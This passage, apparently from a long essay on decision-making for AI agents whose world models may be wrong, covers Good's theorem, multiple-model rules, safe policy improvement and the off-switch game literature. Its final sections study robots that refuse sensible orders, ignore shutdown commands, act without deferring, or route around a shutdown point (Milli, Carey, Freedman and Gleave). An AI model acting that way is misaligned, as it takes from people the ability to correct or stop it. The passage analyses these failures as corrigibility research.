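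Ammann largely agrees with the critics about where the remaining doubt lies. As proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people need to understand and audit those carefully. The revised thesis also includes tools for checking whether new observations fit the model of the environment.

### Are people held to a lower standard?

People can't verify most of what they act on either. A human driver who took the van out on Tuesday would also have expected it to stop within 30 metres and been right only by luck, so she would have lacked knowledge for the same reason as the agent. Reliabilism, the safety condition and internalism don't set stricter conditions for machines' beliefs than for people's.

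But an AI agent often has to meet these conditions in worse circumstances than the driver. She can feel that the pedal is softer than usual, and she may see the garage's invoice on the passenger seat. Neither sign depends on what she believes about the brakes. An agent that fills in its whole table from one learned model has fewer independent sources, so a single fault in the model can make many cells wrong at once. The agent may also compare thousands of plans where the driver compares two, which makes it more exposed to model exploitation.

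In some respects the agent is better placed than the driver. It can keep an exact record of every stop it has made, while the driver has only a general impression. If it notices the first long stop on Tuesday, it can revise its prediction at once and send the correction to every other van with the same pads.

The number of vans can also matter in the opposite way. If a company runs 5,000 vans with the same world model and sends them all to the same garage, every van's agent will be wrong about its brakes on the same morning. This doesn't make it harder for any one agent to know its own stopping distance. But the manager who decides whether to send out the fleet has much more to lose than a single driver, so on an interest-relative view she may need better evidence to know that the brakes are sound.

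An insurer might refuse to cover the vans until somebody had tested the brakes, even if every agent knew its stopping distance that morning. She would be asking for verification, not applying a stricter standard for knowledge. She can't tell from the agents' predictions whether the brake pads are old or new, and she would have the same reason to ask for a test if the drivers were human.

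## What may an agent do when it does not know that its table is right?

The van's agent may have parcels to deliver before anybody can test the brakes. Staying in the depot doesn't avoid the problem, because staying is also an option, and the agent may know just as little about the outcomes of staying. If it doesn't know that its table is accurate, it needs some other basis for choosing.

### Falling back on a weaker table

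If Stu doesn't know that he would be paid, he can't write "$1,500" in the cell for C2. But he may know that he has a 95 per cent chance of being paid. He can then write the expected payout of $1,425 instead, which restores C2's dominance.

Perhaps Stu doesn't know that the chance is 95 per cent either, only that it is at least 80 per cent. C2 then has an expected payout of at least $1,200, which still beats the $1,000 from C1. He can keep lowering this minimum until it reaches two in three, where the expected payouts are equal. The regress ends for him if he reaches a claim that he knows and that still settles the choice.

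A weaker claim doesn't help the van's agent in the same way. It could replace "the van stops within 30 metres" with "the van has a 99 per cent chance of stopping within 35 metres". But if it calculated that chance from journeys with the old brake pads, the weaker claim is also wrong once the garage has fitted the new ones. The agent's probabilities come from the same source as its predictions, so it still has to ask whether they are right.

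Another remedy, as with Savage's omelet, is to divide the states more finely. According to *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, which applies Savage's theory to quantum mechanics, an agent who doesn't know what an act leads to in some state has a problem that was divided incorrectly. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* gives a limit to how many states are needed. With *c* possible consequences and *a* acts, *c*ᵃ states are enough, because that is the number of ways to assign a consequence to each act.

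Suppose the possible consequences of Professor Dec's two bets are losing $200, losing $100, getting nothing, winning $1,000 and winning $1,500. The limit is then 5², or 25 states. No cell in this table can be wrong, because each column is defined by what the two bets would pay. But in one column C1 wins $1,500 and C2 loses $200, so C2 no longer dominates. Stu can be certain of every cell and still not know which bet to take until he deletes some columns or assigns them probabilities, and the table gives him no grounds for either. The limit also assumes a complete list of consequences, which an agent may not have.

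### Looking before choosing

Stu could also ask the bookmaker's other customers whether they were paid. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that getting free information before choosing never makes an agent's expected result worse. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces similar arguments to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

If Ragnar knows that his app is stuck, he should take the bus, because the lift would lose 3 points on average (0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 98). But if he can look out of the window first and would always notice ice, he can take the lift only on mild mornings. This gains 1.9 points on average over always taking the bus.

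If he would miss the ice half the time, taking the lift whenever the road looked clear would lose 0.55 points on average. He should then take the bus whatever he sees, so looking leaves him no better or worse off.

In general, write E₁, E₂ and so on for the possible observations. Good's result is that

Σ P(Eₖ) × maxₐ EU(A | Eₖ) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(Eₖ) × EU(A | Eₖ),

where maxₐ picks the option A that gives the highest value. On the left, the agent looks and chooses the best option for each observation. On the right, it has to choose one option for all of them. An agent that looks could still choose that same option every time, so its expected value can't be lower.

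Weatherson gives an example of a check that takes almost no effort. Ankita is walking to a restaurant and reading baseball scores on her phone at a red light. She is almost certain that she should turn left at the next block, and she is right. If she were wrong, she would walk two blocks out of her way. She could check the map before the lights change and miss only a few seconds of baseball scores. If the detour would be a hundred times as bad as missing the scores, she should look unless her chance of being wrong is below 1 in 100.

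As with Zeno, Weatherson concludes that Ankita doesn't know where the restaurant is, while on Brown's view she could know. On both views, she should look at the map, so she doesn't have to settle what knowledge is before deciding.

Good's theorem depends on several assumptions, one of which is that the observation doesn't change what the options lead to. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz imagines someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who can first find out for free who the villain is, which would spoil the novel. In another of his cases, a predictor has put $1 in a black box if she expected you to look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she didn't. You think each is equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box, with an expected payoff of $1. If you look, you become confident that she predicted it, so you take the black box, which had an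 expected payoff of 50 cents before you looked.

The agent must also expect to use the information well. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, point out that Good's proof needs the agent to know in advance that it will update its probabilities by conditionalisation. They also describe an agent that does so and is still better off not looking. A clock has one hand, 60 positions and no markings, and the agent can read it only to within one position. It may bet that the position is odd or that it is even. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before looking, the agent gives each bet a 50 per cent chance of winning, so it buys neither. If it looks when the hand is at 53, it learns only that the hand is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so it buys the bet on even and loses 60 cents. It would also buy the losing bet at every other position.

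The agent gets the evidence "52, 53 or 54" only when the hand is at 53, so it would avoid this loss if it could tell exactly what its evidence was. Ahmed and Salow admit that their description of the evidence is disputed. They argue that if Good's theorem depends on rejecting that description, the theorem is not as obviously true as it seems.

A more practical difficulty is that an agent with a doubtful table has to use that table to work out what a check is worth. If Ragnar gives ice a probability of zero, he calculates that looking out of the window would gain him nothing. Good's theorem still allows him to look, but if opening the curtains takes any effort, he will decide against it. The mistake that a check would reveal can therefore lead the agent to calculate that the check is worthless. This is a reason to make some checks routine rather than leaving the agent to calculate each time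 whether they are worthwhile.

### Choosing across a set of models

An agent that can't find out which model is right could keep several. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) treats each theory as a possible state of nature, and the list of states contains several theories if the decision maker has no justifiable basis for rejecting all but one.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 that an agent with several probability distributions should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them. If the distributions disagree, the agent stays with what it is already doing. This is a form of dominance with models as the columns. Suppose that it is dry and Ragnar has four models, which differ only in the chance of an ice storm:

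| Chance of an ice storm | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 3.97 | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.82 |
| Lift | 5.47 | 4.94 | 4.41 | 2.82 |

The lift is always better on the first three models, so Ragnar should prefer it if he has only those. When he adds the fourth model, Bewley's rule no longer ranks the two options.

In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Itzhak Gilboa and three co-authors (2010) combine this rule with one that always gives an answer. They call a preference objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince the agent that it is wrong. Under their axioms, objectively rational preferences follow Bewley's rule, and subjectively rational ones rank options by their worst case. If Ragnar considers all four models, he should take the bus, because its lowest value is 3.82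 and the lift's is 2.82. His preference is subjectively but not objectively rational, because a colleague who trusts the 1 per cent model can't convince him that he is wrong, and he can't convince her that the bus is better.

These rules protect the agent only against models in its set, and the set can omit the true model just as Ragnar's table once omitted the ice storm. Suppose he has only the first three models and the true chance of an ice storm is 5 per cent. All three models favour the lift, but taking it loses 3 points on average.

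He could add more models, but each one makes agreement among them harder. If he included every possible assignment of probabilities to the listed states, Bewley's rule would favor the lift only if it was better in each state, as in ordinary dominance. His argument would again depend on the list of states. *Coping with Inductive Risk* says that decision theory does not try to handle possibilities missing from such a list.

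Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Lars Peter Hansen and two co-authors, in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, first circulated in 2020, consider an agent that fears all its models are wrong. The agent also considers distributions outside its set Q, but takes them less seriously the further they are from it. In the best-known version, the value of an option is

min over *p* of [E*ₚ*(*u*) + λ × min over *q* in Q of R(*p* ‖ *q*)].

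Here E*ₚ*(*u*) is the option's expected value under *p*, and R, called relative entropy, measures how far *p* is from a model *q*. A smaller λ means the agent is more afraid of being wrong. Suppose Ragnar's only model gives ice a 1 per cent chance. Without this fear, the lift is worth 4.94 and the bus 3.94. With a λ of 100, the lift's value falls to 4.13 and the bus's barely changes. With a λ of 50, the lift is worth only 2.46, less than the bus, so Ragnar should take the bus.

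This approach is more realistic than trusting the set, but the choice now depends on λ, and Ragnar needs a reason to set λ at 50 rather than 100. The approach also cannot account for an outcome that every model in the set rules out. If they all give ice a probability of zero, relative entropy is infinite for any distribution that gives ice a positive probability, so the agent ignores ice at every λ above zero, however much it fears being wrong.

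Keeping several models can also weaken the case for checking. *Can free evidence be bad?*, by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, shows that Good's theorem does not hold for agents with imprecise probabilities under the plausible existing rules for how they should choose. An agent that keeps several models out of caution may therefore reject information that would be worth having if it trusted only one.

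Some theorists have tried to do without a given list of states. In *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), the decision maker constructs the states while thinking about the problem. *Empirical Decision Theory* (December 2025) uses recorded acts and their consequences without listing states. An agent that works this way can't omit a state from its table, but its record may still contain no journeys in an ice storm.

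### Keeping a policy that has worked

An agent with a good record may not need to predict everything, because it can continue to do what has worked. In safe policy improvement, it leaves a tested policy only if the evidence makes it very likely that a new one is at least about as good. With *J* again standing for true expected return, the usual guarantee is

P(*J*(new) ≥ *J*(old) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ζ is the loss the designer will tolerate and δ is the accepted chance of a larger one.

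Suppose the van's agent scores each day between 0 and 1, and its old way of planning routes has long averaged 0.70. It tries a new way for 100 days and averages 0.80. If the days are independent, a standard lower limit on the new policy's true average, with a 5 per cent chance of error, is

0.80 − √(ln 20 / (2 × 100)) ≈ 0.68.

This limit is below 0.70, so the agent should keep the old policy. If the average were still 0.80 after 400 days, the limit would be 0.74 and the agent could switch.

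Usually the agent has only records of the old policy, which may contain little about the actions a new one would take. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), Romain Laroche, Paul Trichelair and Rémi Tachet des Combes let the new policy change the probability of an action in a given situation only if the records contain enough examples of it to trust the model. In that situation, the new policy takes every other action exactly as often as the old one did.

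Philipp Scholl and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, found and corrected errors in the theory behind a softer version of this method. They also compared two ways to handle uncertainty. Methods that lowered the estimated value of uncertain actions did better on average, but methods that restricted the policy produced good results more consistently. Patrick Wienhöft and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, proved tighter bounds and significantly reduced the data the guarantee requires.

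Like the certificates for single comparisons, these guarantees assume that conditions stay as they were when the agent collected its data. The van's policy of keeping 35 metres behind the vehicle in front may have an excellent record with the old brake pads, but it becomes dangerous once the garage fits the new ones. The guarantee would still hold for the recorded conditions, in which a new policy would have done about as well as the old one, but it would not show that either policy is safe with the new pads.

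### The off-switch game

An agent that can't settle a question from its own records can ask a person. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that wants to do what is best for someone but is unsure what that is. It is considering one action, worth *u* to her. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell her its plan and wait. She knows *u*, so if she is perfectly rational, she lets the robot act when *u* is positive and switches it off when *u* is negative.

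Waiting is therefore worth max(*u*, 0). This is at least as good as acting or stopping whatever *u* is. Suppose that *u* is +10 with a probability of 0.6 and −10 with a probability of 0.4:

| | *u* = +10 (0.6) | *u* = −10 (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for her decision | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting weakly dominates both alternatives, so the robot doesn't need the probabilities to choose it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the theorem that information never has a negative expected value. By waiting, the robot in effect gets a free and perfectly reliable observation of whether *u* is positive.

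The dominance argument relies on the assumption that she never makes a mistake. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *q*, waiting has an expected value of 10(1 − *q*) in the first column and −10*q* in the second. Its overall expected value is

0.6 × 10(1 − *q*) − 0.4 × 10*q* = 6 − 10*q*.

Waiting is worth more than acting only if *q*, the probability that she makes a mistake, is below 0.4. But waiting stops being dominant as soon as *q* is above 0, because acting is then better than waiting when *u* is +10, and switching off is better than waiting when *u* is −10. If she makes a mistake one time in ten, the robot should still wait, since waiting is worth 5 and acting is worth 2, but it now has to compare probabilities, including *q*, to decide this.

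Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to any beliefs about *u* and about the person's mistakes, including different error rates for good and bad actions. They also observe that any irrationality in this game amounts to some probability of choosing wrongly.

The more confident the robot is that its action is good, the less error it will tolerate. If it thinks *u* is +10 with probability 0.95, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*q*, so it waits only if *q* is below 0.05. This can be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show an unaccompanied toddler a big red off switch.

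But the robot may be overconfident. Suppose that, like the Gemini agent, it puts its chance of success at 77 per cent when the true figure is 22 per cent, and that the person is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The robot would calculate that acting was worth 5.4 and waiting 4.7, so it would act. In fact, acting would be worth −5.6 and waiting −0.8, and the best choice would be to switch itself off.

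### When the person lacks information

A rational person can also make a bad decision because she doesn't know enough. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an AI assistant that has code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

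| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The user does better, averaging 7/4, if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. So waiting isn't always best, even when the user is perfectly rational. If the assistant could tell the user everything it had observed, it could always leave the decision to them, but Garber and colleagues show that allowing only limited communication can make the best assistant defer less often.

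Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds a cost for asking. A warehouse robot has discovered that a shelf is about to collapse. Taking an item from it is worth 430 to the human operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a hazard, so she values the plan at +49 on average and would approve it if she learned nothing from the robot's question. The robot foresees this, so it takes the item without spending 100 to ask, and the shelf collapses. If she understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, it would ask, she would stop it, and they would lose only the 100.

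The original argument also covers only one decision. In the forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave consider a robot that makes proposals over many rounds. If the person tells it to switch off after its first proposal, the robot learns that the proposal was bad. But it may have a better one later, so it has a reason to stay on. They restore its incentive to switch off by letting the person answer "wait" when she wants to reject a proposal but keep the robot running. They add that the robots in their examples usually pause or act cautiously when they disobey, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the person rejected.

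### When the robot's model is wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies these effects in a robot that learns a person's preferences from her orders. The robot assumes that she cares about certain features of each action and estimates how much each one matters to her. In simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the relevant features obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than one that followed every order. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often and still did better than one that followed every order.

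A missing feature can make a sensible order look like a dominated option. For example, suppose a robot driver considers only time and fuel, and assumes people want to use less of both. If its passenger asks for the longer route because she likes the view, the shorter one is better under every set of preferences in the robot's model, so the robot will refuse however often she asks.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and checks how often its model would have led it to disobey someone's first order. With the learning method they recommend, such disagreement should be rare if the model is right, so frequent disagreement suggests that the robot should keep obeying. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that would pass a test like this and still behave badly afterwards.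 It can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it records both as the same action. It therefore predicts the person's behaviour perfectly during the trial, but always performs the bad action once the trial ends.

Carey's main example turns on a single wrong sign. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. A safe action is worth 1. In one robot in ten, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus:

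| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, value in the faulty robot | 2 | 54 |

In the faulty robot's table, the risky action strictly dominates the safe one. The robot is uncertain about θ, as it should be according to the off-switch argument, but it prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so no order can change its choice, not even an order to shut down. In 5 per cent of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points. Since nobody can gain more than 2 points in this game, the person's expected result is negative whatever orders she gives.

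Carey points out that earlier theorems about obedient robots assume that the robot has the correct probabilities for the person's preferences, and a robot with this error doesn't. If the designers program it to shut down whenever the person tells it to, she can order the safe action first and then a shutdown if the robot disobeys, which gives her an expected result of 0.9. Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module that people can verify even when they can't verify the rest of the system. The designers would need to know that the module works, which is much easier than knowing that the robot's whole table is accurate. They would also have to remove any incentive for the robot to avoid the module. In another version of the game, the faulty robot takes a route that bypasses the point where the person can shut it down.
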